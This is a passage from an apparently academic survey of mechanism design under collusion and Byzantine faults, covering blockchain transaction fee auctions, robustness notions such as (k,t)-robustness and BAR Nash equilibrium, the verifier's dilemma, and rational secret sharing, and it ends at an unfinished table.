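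The theorem extends to off-chain-agreement-proofness, but only for truthful mechanisms, and the example with two bidding strategies shows that this restriction is necessary. The extension also needs the condition on the miner, because a second-price auction without burning is truthful for users and off-chain-agreement-proof, and fails only because the miner can add fake bids. Chung and Shi proved earlier, without that condition, that when space is limited, no non-trivial mechanism is both incentive compatible for users and resistant to collusion between the miner and even one user.

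All these theorems apply only when users compete for places in a block. When the block has room for everyone willing to pay the price, EIP-1559 resists collusion between the miner and any number of users. Chung and colleagues counted about 2.3 percent of Ethereum's blocks as full in the first five weeks of 2024. The conflict is therefore rare on Ethereum, but it arises when demand surges, such as during a popular sale of digital collectibles.

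The theorems also depend on how much coordination the reference strategy may include. For example, one mechanism charges a fixed price, burns all of it and chooses at random among the users willing to pay. It counts as off-chain-agreement-proof if the reference strategy may require users with lower values to stay out whenever others value the places more.

Elaine Shi, Hao Chung and Ke Wu showed that if a cryptographic protocol carries out the auction in place of the miner, a mechanism can resist collusion between the miner and one user, but not between the miner and two or more users. It is an open question whether cryptography can get around the theorem about the coalition of everybody.

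Gafni and Yaish independently proved the result for deterministic mechanisms and blocks with one place. They measure collusion against truthful bids, so their version of off-chain-agreement-proofness is close to the global condition. They show that every mechanism with this property gives the place to the highest bidder if she bids at least some amount $r$, and burns exactly $r$. This leaves only the payment to choose. The mechanism is truthful for users only if the winner pays the second-highest bid or $r$, whichever is higher. But the payment must depend only on the winning bid, or the miner could gain by adding fake bids. No payment rule meets both conditions, so the only remaining mechanism never sells the place.

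For randomised mechanisms, they proved that the worst-case joint payoff is at most 84.2 percent of the best possible. Chung and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it rules out every mechanism that ever confirms a transaction.

### Collusion-proofness against off-chain influence

Even with unlimited space, resistance to collusion conflicts with off-chain influence proofness, which rules out profitable schemes outside the protocol such as the miner's entry fee. Ganesh and colleagues prove this conflict using a collusion condition that is essentially side-contract-proofness for the miner and one user.

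The reason is easiest to see for a posted price $Q$ of which the protocol burns $B$. If $B$ is less than $Q$, a user whose value lies between the two can profitably collude with the miner. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the price is 0.6 and the burn is 0.2. A user with a value of 0.5 would not buy. But if the miner secretly returns 0.2 to her, she pays 0.4 and gains 0.1, and the miner keeps 0.2 after the burn. The protocol can prevent every such deal only by burning the whole price, but then the miner can profit by charging an entry fee, as under EIP-1559. With uniform values, off-chain influence proofness requires a burn of $2Q-1$, which equals $Q$ only at a price of 1, when essentially nobody buys.

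The price of 0.6 with a burn of 0.2 is off-chain influence proof, even though the miner can profit from a secret rebate to a user with a value of 0.5, because she does not know which users have that value. If she offers everyone a rebate of 0.2, users who would have paid 0.6 take it too. She then earns 0.2 from 60 percent of users, an average of 0.12 per user, instead of 0.4 from 40 percent, an average of 0.16. The rebate is profitable only if the colluding user tells the miner their true value.

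### Whether colluders can trust one another

Ganesh and colleagues point out that the usual definitions of collusion mostly describe parties who share their profits, such as a company that produces blocks and also has its own transactions to include. A miner and an unrelated user are more likely to sign a contract with fixed payments, and the user will look for the best way to exploit it.

Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, treat a collusion as a mechanism of its own, with a rule that turns the members' reports into bids and a schedule of payments among them. They count it as a threat only if no user can gain by misreporting to the other colluders and the miner cannot gain by hiding or inventing bids. Each member must also expect, before the users learn their values, to do at least as well as without the collusion.

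Suppose the protocol sells a place for 10 and burns nothing. A buyer who values the place at 5 could pay 10 and get 6 back from the miner, which leaves her with a gain of 1 and the miner with 4. But a buyer who values it at 20 could pretend to value it at 5 and ask for the same deal. She would gain 16 instead of 10, and the miner would get 4 instead of 10. The miner could remove the reason to lie by returning 5 to every buyer. This would effectively halve the price, so it would raise the miner's revenue only if it more than doubled the number of buyers.

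Users have reason to distrust the miner as well. Suppose several users are willing to pay the fixed price and the miner offers to hold a private second-price auction among them. She can invent a rival bid to raise the winner's payment.

Ferreira and colleagues show that, for a single user whose value comes from a well-behaved distribution, the deterministic truthful mechanisms that resist this kind of collusion are exactly the posted prices with a constant burn $b$ and a price between $b$ and the price that maximises the miner's revenue given that burn. If the price is above this range, a discount benefits both the miner and the user. Within the range, a discount would cost the miner money and an increase would hurt the user, so they cannot agree on a change.

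With uniform values, the upper limit is $(1+b)/2$. If the burn is 0.2, any price from 0.2 to 0.6 resists self-interested colluders, whereas colluders who trusted each other completely would defeat every price except 0.2. Off-chain influence proofness requires a price of 0.6, so in this case the conflict that Ganesh and colleagues found disappears if colluders remain self-interested towards one another.

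The safe prices do not always form a single range. In one example with a less regular distribution and no burn, prices up to 0.38 and from 0.66 to 0.85 are safe. From any price in between, the miner and the user would both prefer to move down to 0.38. The theorems cover only one user and assume that the mechanism confirms nobody if more than one bid arrives. It is not clear how much of the result would hold if users competed for places.

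Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, instead assume that colluders trust each other completely. The colluding bidders act as one, see all bids, pay each other and exchange items after the sale. The auctioneer is honest and sells several identical items to bidders who each want one.

Standard auctions are vulnerable to collusion. Suppose there are two items and each winner pays the highest losing bid. Ann, Ben and Dora collude and value an item at 10, 9 and 8, while Cal, an outsider, values one at 2. Ann and Ben win and pay 8 each if everyone bids honestly, but only 2 each if Dora bids zero. A fixed price prevents this, but if the auctioneer chooses winners at random among those willing to pay, colluders with low values can enter the draw and pass any items they win to members with high values.

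Kudva and colleagues use a machine learning classifier to predict which bidders are colluding, for example from data on earlier auctions. Their auction calculates one price from the bids of the predicted non-colluders and sells to them first. The predicted colluders can buy any remaining items at the same price. To keep non-colluders truthful, the auction reads their bids from lowest to highest and never sets the price below a bid it has used, so no bidder can profit from influencing the price.

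If the classifier makes no mistakes, truthful bidding is optimal even for colluders. Their bids affect neither the price nor the number of items left for them, and they can redistribute those items among themselves anyway. If the classifier makes mistakes, truthful bidding is still optimal for non-colluders, but a colluder it missed can bid low to reduce the price. In the worst-case bounds, falsely accusing an honest bidder does more damage than missing a colluder, because the honest bidder loses her priority.

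They also simulated auctions of 10 items among 110 bidders, with two distributions of values. When 90 percent of bidders colluded, revenue in the auction where winners pay the highest losing bid fell to 49 or 39 percent of its level without collusion, depending on the distribution. With perfect classification, their auction kept at least 93 or 80 percent of that level. Even when bidders were classified by coin toss, it avoided the worst losses, which suggests that much of the protection comes from how the auction sets its price rather than accurate detection.

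The approach is hard to transfer to transaction fee auctions, where the miner may be one of the colluders and a bidder with a bad record can open a new account. The theorems also treat the classifier's labels as given. Since a bidder labelled as a colluder has to wait for leftover items, real colluders would have a reason to learn how the classifier works and evade it.

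## Agents with unknown or hostile aims

A mechanism can deter colluders who want money by making collusion unprofitable. This doesn't work against Byzantine agents, who may do anything. An equilibrium condition doesn't limit the damage they do either, because it only compares a deviator's payoff with what she would have got by complying.

Even a dominant strategy does not protect an agent from others who want to harm her. When Ben raises his bid out of spite in the second-price auction, Ann's best bid is still her honest one, but she is worse off than if he had bid honestly.

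### Immunity and robustness

Halpern describes a condition for this problem that he and several co-authors introduced in 2006. A strategy profile $s$ is t-immune if no group of up to $t$ agents can make anyone outside the group worse off, whatever they do. In symbols, for every set $T$ of at most $t$ agents and every joint plan $\tau_T$ they might follow,

$$u_i(\tau_T, s_{-T}) \;\ge\; u_i(s) \quad \text{for every } i \notin T.$$

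Truthful bidding in the second-price auction is therefore not even 1-immune.

A profile is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and no coalition $K$ of up to $k$ rational agents gains by deviating, whatever a separate set $T$ of up to $t$ Byzantine agents does:

$$u_i(\tau_T, s_{-T}) \;\ge\; u_i(s'_K, \tau_T, s_{-(K\cup T)}) \quad \text{for every } i \in K.$$

When $t = 0$, this is k-resilience, and a (1,0)-robust profile is a Nash equilibrium. Some authors use a weaker version, in which some members of the coalition may gain by deviating, but not all of them.

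The second inequality requires more than resilience and immunity separately, because honest play must remain a best reply to every possible fault. A shop with unlimited stock and a fixed price meets this condition because what each customer gets depends only on whether she buys. In most mechanisms, what each person gets also depends on what others do. Halpern notes that robust equilibria other than Nash equilibrium are not guaranteed to exist, although a mediator can make them possible in some games.

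### Fault-tolerant implementation

Eliaz (2002) brought the same concern into economics in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*. In his model, the agents know one another's preferences but the designer does not. Up to $k$ agents are faulty, and nobody knows which ones or how they will behave. They may be confused or malicious, or they may care about something the mechanism does not offer. Eliaz gives the example of Israeli Arabs who clearly preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed away from the polls to show that they could punish Barak.

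A profile is a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if each agent's action is best for her no matter what any $k$ of the others do, as long as the rest follow the profile. With $k = 0$ this is a Nash equilibrium, and with $k = n-1$, where $n$ is the number of agents, it is a dominant-strategy equilibrium.

Eliaz adds a requirement on outcomes as well as incentives. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is fault-tolerant for every $k$, but one confused bidder who bids far too much wins the item instead of the person who values it most. A mechanism therefore implements the designer's goal only if its fault-tolerant equilibria produce exactly the outcomes she wants, and the outcome is still one she wants after any $k$ agents depart from such an equilibrium.

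One of his examples is the award of a prize such as an apartment. Each agent would most like to win it. Otherwise, each wants it to go to the person who values it most, and would rather nobody got it than someone undeserving. There are five agents, one of whom may be faulty. Each names a winner, and the mechanism works as follows.

- If at least four agents name the same person, that person wins.
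- If exactly three do, that person still wins, unless the other two both name the same third person, who is neither of them. The third person then wins.
- Otherwise the designer keeps the prize, with some exceptions.

Suppose Dora deserves the prize and everyone plans to name her. If Eve names Cal by mistake, Dora still has four votes. Ann could join Eve and hand the prize to Cal, but Ann prefers Dora to Cal. Ann can't win the prize herself, because two dissenters may not choose one of themselves. So naming Dora is best for Ann whatever a single faulty agent does.

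Now suppose everyone plans to name Cal, who doesn't deserve the prize. If Ann thinks Ben might name Dora, she should name Dora too, since their two votes would give Dora the prize. So naming Cal is not a best reply to every possible fault, and the unanimous lie is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium.

Eliaz's general theorem requires at least $2k+3$ agents to tolerate $k$ faulty ones, so five are needed to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two. The designer's goal must permit any outcome that all agents, or all but one, like best. It must also be k-monotonic, which means that if it permits an outcome $c$ under one set of preferences but not under another, there must be some outcome $b$ and a group of at least $k+1$ agents who all liked $c$ at least as much as $b$ under the first set, at least one of whom prefers $b$ to $c$ under the second. The group must be this large because a challenge by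 only $k$ agents might come entirely from faulty ones. Eliaz also proves that a weaker version of this condition is necessary. A rule that follows one person's wishes fails even the weaker version, which makes sense because that person may be faulty.

The unanimous lie about Cal is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If Ann is sure that everyone else will name him, her vote makes no difference. Eliaz argues that such equilibria are hard to sustain because agents need to know what the others expect of the faulty ones, whereas a fault-tolerant equilibrium requires no such predictions. He acknowledges that this treats some beliefs as more reasonable than others. This is a weak point in the argument, because five people who all believe that nobody is faulty could easily get stuck in the lie.

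### Byzantine, altruistic and rational agents

Designers of networks with many separate owners face a similar mixture of people. The usual fault-tolerance theory allows for some Byzantine computers and assumes the rest are honest, but on such a network almost every owner might benefit from cheating. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) therefore allows for three classes of participant: Byzantine nodes, rational nodes, and altruistic nodes, which follow the protocol even when doing so is against their own interest.

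They distinguish two guarantees. The stricter one is that following the protocol exactly is in every rational node's interest. The looser one is that the service still works as specified even if rational nodes deviate from the protocol.

They then built BAR-B, a backup system for groups such as students in a dormitory. Members store encrypted pieces of one another's files. A selfish member would like to have her own files stored while secretly deleting everyone else's, so the system uses several measures to discourage this.

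A member who accepts a piece signs a receipt. If she later signs and returns the wrong data, the two messages prove her guilt and the others expel her.

Silence is harder to punish, because Ben may claim that Ann ignored a request he never sent. The members therefore run a shared record. If Ben sends his request through it, everyone can see whether Ann answers in time. To save bandwidth, Ben normally registers only a summary and sends the request to Ann directly. She answers because he would otherwise send the whole request through the record, which would burden her more.

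Other rules remove small temptations.

- A member sometimes has to report either a command she received or the fact that she received none. The second message would naturally be shorter, so the designers made it as long as the longest possible command.
- Members who send certain messages too early or too late have to do extra work, which the system calls penance. The member who reports them is excused from handling the resulting messages, so honest reporting costs her nothing.
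- The right to propose commands rotates, which gives everyone a stake in keeping the record going.

Aiyer and colleagues also assume that rational members guard against the worst case, which gives them another reason to comply. If Ann skips a message to Ben, he stops dealing with her until she sends it. Up to $f$ Byzantine members might refuse to deal with her at the same time, and she could then lose access to the system. The chance may be small, but Aiyer and colleagues assume that the service is worth far more to her than what she saves by skipping a message.

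The record needs at least $3f+2$ members to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones, one more than a standard protocol needs. A member whose proposal is late has an interest in how the delay is resolved, so the protocol excludes her from that decision and the extra member takes her place. The prototype backed up 100 MB to ten computers in under four minutes and could recover the data if three of them failed.

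BAR-B depends on a trusted authority that controls who may join, so it offers no defence against false names in an open network. It also counts colluding members as Byzantine, and its guarantees fail if more than $f$ members are Byzantine.

The system does not rely on altruistic members, but in 2010 Edmund Wong, Joshua Leners and Lorenzo Alvisi proposed using them to sustain cooperation in a node's last exchange before it leaves a network. A departing node has no future service to lose, so it has no selfish reason to contribute. If others expect this, earlier cooperation can break down too. In the 2010 model, some altruism is both necessary and sufficient for cooperation in the last exchange. But altruists can also make matters worse if selfish nodes leave all the work to them.

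### Regret and the cost of messages

The main objection to (k,t)-robustness is that it is too demanding. A robust equilibrium requires a strategy that nobody would regret, whatever the Byzantine agents do. *Regret-freedom isn't free* (Wong, Levy and colleagues, technical report, 2011) illustrates the problem with car insurance. A driver will regret buying theft insurance if nobody steals her car, and will regret not buying it if somebody does. The report adds a third case, in which an eccentric millionaire gives \$1,000,000 to people without insurance. No decision is best in all three cases, so the driver has no strategy that meets the requirement.

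In a large class of games, no $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium with $k$ and $t$ at least 1 gives anyone a positive payoff. This holds when sending or receiving a message lowers an agent's payoff by $γ$, nobody benefits unless some agents communicate, and an agent cannot prove on her own that she sent a message.

1. If anyone benefits, somebody has to send a first message. Say that Ann, before hearing from anyone, writes to Ben with probability $\alpha > 0$.

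2. Suppose Ben is Byzantine and has crashed, so he never sends anything.

3. Ann could follow the same strategy but leave out her message to Ben. Nobody else would notice, because Ben is silent and Ann could not have proved that she wrote to him. The outcome is the same and she saves $\alpha\gamma$ on average.

4. Honest play is therefore not a best reply to this fault.

Relaxing the definition a little doesn't help much. If the rational agents know which agents are Byzantine but not what they will do, then in any such equilibrium the rational agents never send messages to the Byzantine ones. Even that equilibrium fails if a Byzantine agent might, like the millionaire, reward a message by more than it costs to send. If the rational agents instead know how the Byzantine agents will behave but not who they are, the equilibrium still fails when the known behaviour is to crash at the start.

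The theorem does not apply if payoffs depend only on the outcome, as in the examples for which Halpern and his co-authors found robust equilibria. The gain in the proof is also only what a player saves by not sending an unnecessary message, so the argument would not apply to a definition that ignored gains of that size. But small gains matter in a system like BAR-B, whose designers lengthened a message to stop members from saving bandwidth.

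Wong and colleagues recommend that analysts instead specify what rational agents expect of Byzantine ones. The agents might assign probabilities to the possible faults or plan for the worst case. They illustrate the second approach with a network in which each node decides in every round whether to write to each of the others, and benefits if enough of them write to it. A node keeps writing to another until that node fails to write back, and stops writing to everyone once more than $t$ nodes have failed to write back.

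If Ann saves money by not writing to Ben, then in the worst case $t$ Byzantine nodes also ignore him in the same round. He counts $t+1$ failures and stops writing to anyone. The others react in the same way and the service collapses. If there are ten nodes, two of them Byzantine, each node needs messages from five others, and payoffs lose a tenth of their value each round, Ann's fear of the Byzantine nodes keeps her honest as long as the benefit per round is at least about 20.6 times the cost of a message.

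### Best replies to the worst case

Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, turn this idea into a general solution concept. Let $F$ be the set of Byzantine agents, $G$ the rational ones and $H$ the honest ones, who always follow the protocol. A profile $s^*_G$ for the rational agents is a BAR Nash equilibrium if each of them does as well as possible in the worst case, given what the other rational and honest agents do:

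$$s^*_i \in \arg\max_{s_i}\; \min_{s_F}\; u_i\big(s_F, s_i, s^*_{G\setminus\{i\}}, s_H\big) \quad \text{for every } i \in G.$$

Unlike (k,t)-robustness, this condition covers only one rational deviator at a time and only the fault that hurts her most. It also does not require immunity, so the honest agents may still suffer badly.

Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game if agents may randomise. More generally, it exists if the set of strategies is convex and compact, payoffs are continuous, and each rational agent's payoff is concave in her own strategy. Reynouard and colleagues prove this by replacing each rational agent's payoff with its minimum over everything the Byzantine agents could do. The new payoffs are still continuous and concave, so a standard theorem gives a Nash equilibrium of the new game, which is the equilibrium they want. The proof does not show that honest play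 is that equilibrium.

Their first example is a company with two servers. The old server always works and gives each user a payoff of 1. The new one is faster and gives each user 2, but if too many people connect, it crashes and everyone on it gets 0. Suppose there are ten employees and the new server can handle four.

If everyone is rational, four people using the new server and six using the old one is an equilibrium. Nobody on the old server wants to switch, because a fifth user would crash the new one. But if one of the six on the old server is Byzantine, she can switch and reduce four colleagues' payoffs from 2 to 0, so the arrangement is not 1-immune. No robust equilibrium exists in this game, because a rational employee who picks the new server would regret it if someone crashed it, and one who picks the old server would regret it if the new one had a free place.

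However, there is a BAR Nash equilibrium. With nine rational employees and one Byzantine employee, three of the rational employees use the new server and six use the old one. The three are safe even if the Byzantine employee joins them. If a fourth rational employee switched to the new server, the Byzantine employee could crash it, so the fourth employee's worst-case payoff would be 0 instead of 1.

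This works only if they know that exactly one employee is Byzantine. If there are two, the Byzantine employees can crash the new server with three rational users on it. If there are none, a place stays empty and someone on the old server should take it. Reynouard and colleagues therefore define two stronger versions, for equilibria in which all rational agents use the same strategy. The strategy is locally stable if it remains an equilibrium when the numbers of Byzantine and rational agents change slightly. It is globally stable if it remains an equilibrium for all numbers up to given limits. For example, if six employees are Byzantine, staying on the old server is a locally stable equilibrium for the rational ones. It isn't globally stable, because any of them would switch if no employees were Byzantine.

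### Agents who skip costly checks

Reynouard and colleagues apply these definitions to the verifier's dilemma, a problem for blockchains whose participants vote on each new block. One agent proposes a block, and the others should check it and endorse it only if it is valid. The block joins the chain if it gets enough endorsements, called a quorum. Each endorser of an accepted block earns a reward $r$. Checking costs $c$, much less than $r$, and everyone suffers a large loss if the chain accepts an invalid block.

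If nearly everyone is honest, valid blocks pass and invalid ones fail whatever Ann does, so she can safely endorse blocks without checking them. With $r = 10$ and $c = 1$, she earns 9 from a valid block if she checks it and 10 if she doesn't, so she stops checking. But if enough rational agents reason the same way, nobody may be left to stop an invalid block.

Checking is worthwhile for Ann only if her endorsement could be the one that lets an invalid block through. Suppose there are 101 agents and the quorum is 51. If the Byzantine agents endorse only invalid blocks and everyone else is careful, Ann's vote matters only when there are exactly 50 Byzantine agents. With 51, they could pass invalid blocks without her. If the quorum is two thirds, as in many real protocols, honest checking is not an equilibrium for any number of Byzantine agents. Reynouard and colleagues see a conflict between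 two fields here. Engineers try to ensure that no single participant matters, but a selfish participant won't check a block if the check makes no difference.

A natural remedy is to fine anyone who endorses an invalid block, whether or not it reaches the quorum. Let $p$ be the share of proposed blocks that are invalid and $L_e$ the fine. When invalid blocks fail anyway, endorsing without checking saves Ann $c$ and costs her $pL_e$ on average, so she checks if $pL_e > c$. With a fine of 1,000, she checks if more than one block in a thousand is invalid. But if nobody is Byzantine, every proposed block is valid, so Ann never pays a fine and again stops checking.

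The second remedy is to inject errors deliberately. A private random draw occasionally gives the proposer the right to submit an invalid block as a trap. She later reveals the draw and collects her usual reward, while those who endorsed the block pay the fine. Blind endorsement can never gain an agent more than $r + c$ per block compared with checking, so it is always worse if traps appear with probability

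$$p_{\text{trap}} > \frac{r+c}{L_e}.$$

In the example, this means slightly more than 1.1 percent of blocks. A larger fine would allow fewer traps.

| Rules | Numbers of Byzantine agents (out of 101) for which honest checking is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Rewards only | 50 |
| Rewards and fines | 1 to 50 |
| Rewards, fines and traps | 0 to 50 |

With traps, honest checking is globally stable, and no better result is possible because 51 Byzantine agents could stop every valid block. Blind endorsement is no longer an equilibrium, however many agents are Byzantine.

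If too few agents are unconditionally honest to reach the quorum, another bad equilibrium can survive in which no rational agent checks or endorses blocks, since no block would pass anyway. Reynouard and colleagues advise against fining inactivity, because it looks the same as a lost network connection.

Agents could also collude by having one member of a group check each block and tell the others. This saves money but lets a Byzantine member mislead the whole group. Paying part of the fine to whoever reports a bad endorsement would give members a reason to betray the group. This works if they meet only once, but if they meet repeatedly, the savings from future collusion may exceed the reward. The paper leaves that case open.

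### Keeping the outcome acceptable

A designer who can't keep the outcome ideal after a deviation might settle for one that is tolerable. Gavan and Penta (2022), in *Safe Implementation*, let her specify two sets of outcomes for each state of the world θ: those she wants, $F(\theta)$, and a usually larger set that she would accept, $A(\theta)$. As in Eliaz's model, the agents know the state and she does not. A mechanism safely implements $F$ if its Nash equilibria in each state produce exactly the outcomes in $F(\theta)$, and if, for every such equilibrium $m^*$,

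$$g(m) \in A(\theta) \quad \text{whenever } m \text{ differs from } m^* \text{ in at most } k \text{ agents' messages.}$$

Here $g$ is the rule that turns messages into outcomes. The second condition covers mistakes and malice, but it also means the designer can't keep people honest by threatening an outcome that she would never carry out.

In one of the paper's examples, three firms each have a monopoly in their own country. A competition authority can keep the status quo, open all the markets that the firms are able to enter, or let the indebted firm 3 go bankrupt and divide its market between the other two, who must pay its debts. Demand in firm 3's market may be weak, medium or high, and the firms know which but the authority does not.

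| Demand | Firms 1 and 2 prefer, in order | Firm 3 prefers, in order | Authority wants | Authority accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Status quo, open, bankruptcy | Status quo, open, bankruptcy | Status quo | Status quo, open |
| Medium | Open, status quo, bankruptcy | Status quo, open, bankruptcy | Open | Status quo, open |
| High | Bankruptcy, status quo, open | Status quo, open, bankruptcy | Open | All three |

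Suppose demand is high and all the firms pretend it is weak. They get the status quo, which they all prefer to open markets. The authority can break this agreement only by offering firm 1 or 2 something better for exposing the lie, and the only better outcome is the bankruptcy of firm 3. But then the same firm could make the same report when demand really is weak and bankrupt firm 3, which the authority does not accept. The authority therefore has to keep the status quo when demand is high too. Without the safety requirement, it could get what it wants in all three states.

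This illustrates the necessary condition, which Gavan and Penta call Comonotonicity. Suppose the designer's goal selects one outcome per state, and it selects $x$ in the first state. If, in a second state, no outcome that was acceptable in the first has moved above $x$ in any agent's ranking, she must choose $x$ there too, and everything acceptable in the first state must be acceptable in the second. When demand rises from weak to high, every firm still prefers the status quo to open markets, so the authority has to choose the status quo in both states. The condition is also almost sufficient. Chopra, Gavan and Penta (2025), in *Safe implementation in mixed Nash equilibrium*, find a similar condition for agents who randomise.

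How much the designer must give up for safety depends on the setting. If outcomes can vary continuously and preferences satisfy a standard regularity condition, she can achieve any goal that selects one outcome per state and keep the result arbitrarily close to that outcome, as long as fewer than half of the agents deviate. She can guarantee exactly the same outcome after a deviation only if her goal is the same in every state. If no single agent can change the outcome of an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing her message in any state. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium in every state, so the goal must select that outcome in every state.

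In Eliaz's prize mechanism, the winner depends on who deserves the prize, yet one faulty agent can't change the result. This is consistent with the point above only because Eliaz does not count the unanimous lie about Cal as an equilibrium. A designer who worries that agents might settle on such a lie has to accept some change in the outcome when someone deviates.

### The guarantees compared

The table uses each notion's own limit on the number of deviators. Agents always need to know the mechanism and their own preferences, so the fourth column lists only what else they must know.

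| Notion | Who may deviate | What it protects | What the other agents must know | When it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-immunity | Any t agents, in any way | The payoffs of the others | Nothing more | Only if deviators cannot hurt the others |
| (k,t)-robustness | k rational agents and t Byzantine ones | The payoffs of the others, and the incentive to comply whatever the fault | That the limits hold | Rarely; never with a positive payoff if messages are costly and unprovable |
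| Fault-tolerant implementation | Any k agents, in any way | The designer's goal, and the incentive to comply whatever the fault | One another's preferences, and the limit k | If the goal is k-monotonic, near-unanimous favourites are allowed, and there are at least 2k+3 agents |
| BAR Nash equilibrium | f Byzantine agents, and one rational agent at a time | The incentive to comply in the worst case | How many agents are Byzantine and how many rational | In every finite game with randomisation, though it may not be honest play |
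| Globally stable version | The same, for any numbers up to set limits | The same | Only the limits | Not always; in the voting example, with fines and traps |
| Safe implementation | Any k agents, in any way | An acceptable outcome | The state of the world | Only if Comonotonicity holds, which is almost sufficient |

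## Robust protocols without a trusted mediator

Some robust equilibria rely on a mediator, a trusted party that collects private messages and tells each agent what to do. Halpern illustrates its use with the puzzle about soldiers and traitors that gave Byzantine agents their name. All loyal soldiers must make the same decision, and if their general is loyal, it must be the one he prefers. A mediator makes this trivial, because the general can tell the mediator his preference and the mediator can pass it on to everyone.

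Agents in a network of strangers often have no mediator they all trust, so they have to send messages directly to one another, which gives them new ways to deviate. The general can tell Ann to attack and Ben to retreat, and Ben can misreport to Ann what he heard. An agent who learns the result early can also stop sending messages before the others learn it.

### Sharing a secret

The last of these problems is easiest to see in secret sharing. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) describes heirs whose benefactor hid a pot of gold and split its location among them so that only a large enough group can work it out. Suppose the heirs are Ann, Ben and Cal, all three must cooperate, and the location is the number 5.

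Adi Shamir's 1979 method hides the number in a polynomial, for instance $f(x) = 5 + 2x + x^2$, whose value at zero is the secret. Ann's share is $f(1) = 8$, Ben's is $f(2) = 13$ and Cal's is $f(3) = 20$. Three points determine a quadratic, so together they can compute $3\cdot 8 - 3\cdot 13 + 20 = 5$. Two shares are not enough, because a quadratic through two given points can take any value at zero. Real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a prime, so that two heirs learn nothing about the secret. In general, a polynomial of degree $m-1$ lets any $m$ agents recover the secret.

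Cryptographers usually assumed that some agents were good and the rest bad. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume instead that every agent wants above all to learn the secret, and secondarily wants as few others as possible to learn it.

Suppose the heirs send their shares at the same moment. If Ben and Cal both send theirs, Ann can find the gold whether or not she sends hers, but if she keeps hers, she is the only one who can. If Ben or Cal sends nothing, she gains nothing by sending. Keeping her share is never worse for her than sending it and is sometimes better, so she keeps it. The others reason the same way, so nobody finds the gold.

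Adding more rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to reveal anything useful in the last round, since no reply can follow. The same argument then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague prove that if a protocol has a commonly known limit on its length, nobody learns the secret in any Nash equilibrium that survives repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. The full proof is much harder than this sketch, because each step requires showing that earlier deletions have not removed the strategies needed for the comparison.

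The theorem depends on the condition about deletion. If any two of the three shares were enough, everyone sending their share would be a Nash equilibrium, since one missing share would change nothing. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem by describing it as ruling out every Nash equilibrium with a fixed number of rounds. Halpern and Teague note that the theorem does not hold for subgame perfect equilibria either.

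### Hiding the last round

Their solution is to make many attempts, most of them designed to fail, so that no heir can tell whether the current one is real. Each attempt works as follows.

1. The dealer who split the secret gives each heir a new signed share. Each heir privately picks the number 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise.
2. The heirs find out whether the sum of their numbers is odd, without revealing the numbers themselves.
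3. If the sum is odd, every heir who picked 1 sends her share to the others.
4. If all three shares go out, everyone knows the secret. If the sum was even and nobody sent a share, or it was odd and exactly one heir did, they try again. Anything else means that somebody cheated, and the honest heirs stop for good.

For the second step, Cal splits his number into two random parts and gives one to Ann and the other to Ben. Ben adds his own number to the part he received and tells Ann whether the total is odd. Ann adds Cal's other part and her own number, and so learns whether the sum of all three numbers is odd, but not what either of the others picked. Ben and Cal find out in the same way.

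An odd sum means either all three heirs picked 1 or exactly one did. So if everyone is honest, either all three send their shares or at most one does, and nobody learns the secret alone. A simpler protocol in which each heir tosses a coin and sends her share on heads would fail, because whenever exactly two heirs sent their shares, the third would know the secret and have no reason to continue.

Now suppose that the sum is odd and Ann picked 1, so she is supposed to send her share. If Ben and Cal also picked 1 and she withholds her share, she alone learns the secret. If they both picked 0, they were expecting one share and see none, so they stop and nobody ever learns it. She has no reason to withhold if

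$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}\,u(\text{only she learns}) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}\,u(\text{nobody learns}) \;\le\; u(\text{everyone learns}).$$

Suppose the gold is worth 9 to an heir who finds it alone, 3 to each if they all find it, and nothing if nobody does. With α = 0.4, the chance that the other two both picked 1 is about 31 percent, so withholding is worth 2.77 to Ann on average, less than the 3 she gets by sending. With α = 0.5, withholding would be worth 4.5, so sending is better only if α is below about 0.41.

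A lower α makes cheating less attractive but slows the protocol, because each attempt succeeds only with probability $\alpha^3$. With α = 0.4, the heirs need about 16 attempts on average. If finding the gold alone were worth 101 times as much as finding it together, α could be at most 1/11, and they would need about 1,300 attempts.

The designer therefore has to know roughly how much the agents would gain by cheating. There must also be at least three agents. Halpern and Teague prove that with two agents no protocol satisfies their condition, even one that can go on forever.

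They extend the method to computing a function of everyone's private information, with the agents jointly doing the dealer's job. This works only for functions where the agents would tell a mediator the truth. Suppose several agents want to know whether an odd number of them have some property. If Ann lies to the mediator about whether she has it, everyone gets the wrong answer, but Ann can reverse it and be the only one who knows the right answer.

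### How many agents can replace a mediator

In 2006 Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern asked when $n$ agents can replace a mediator, in general, by sending each other free private messages. The messages must produce the same outcomes as a (k,t)-robust equilibrium of the game with the mediator, one that withstands $k$ rational deviators and $t$ Byzantine agents at once, and must do so just as robustly. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) adds lower bounds that match the known protocols.

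The answer depends partly on whether the agents have a punishment strategy, a plan that makes any group of up to $k+t$ deviators worse off than in the equilibrium if everyone else follows it. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and each agent has to name it. An agent who is wrong gets −3, and one who is right gets 1 if everyone else is also right and 2 otherwise. If the exchange of shares breaks down, the others can all name 0. A deviator who doesn't know the secret then expects −1 from naming 0 and −½ from naming 1, compared with 1 from honest play.

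| Tools available | Number of agents | Smallest $n$ for $k=2$, $t=1$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
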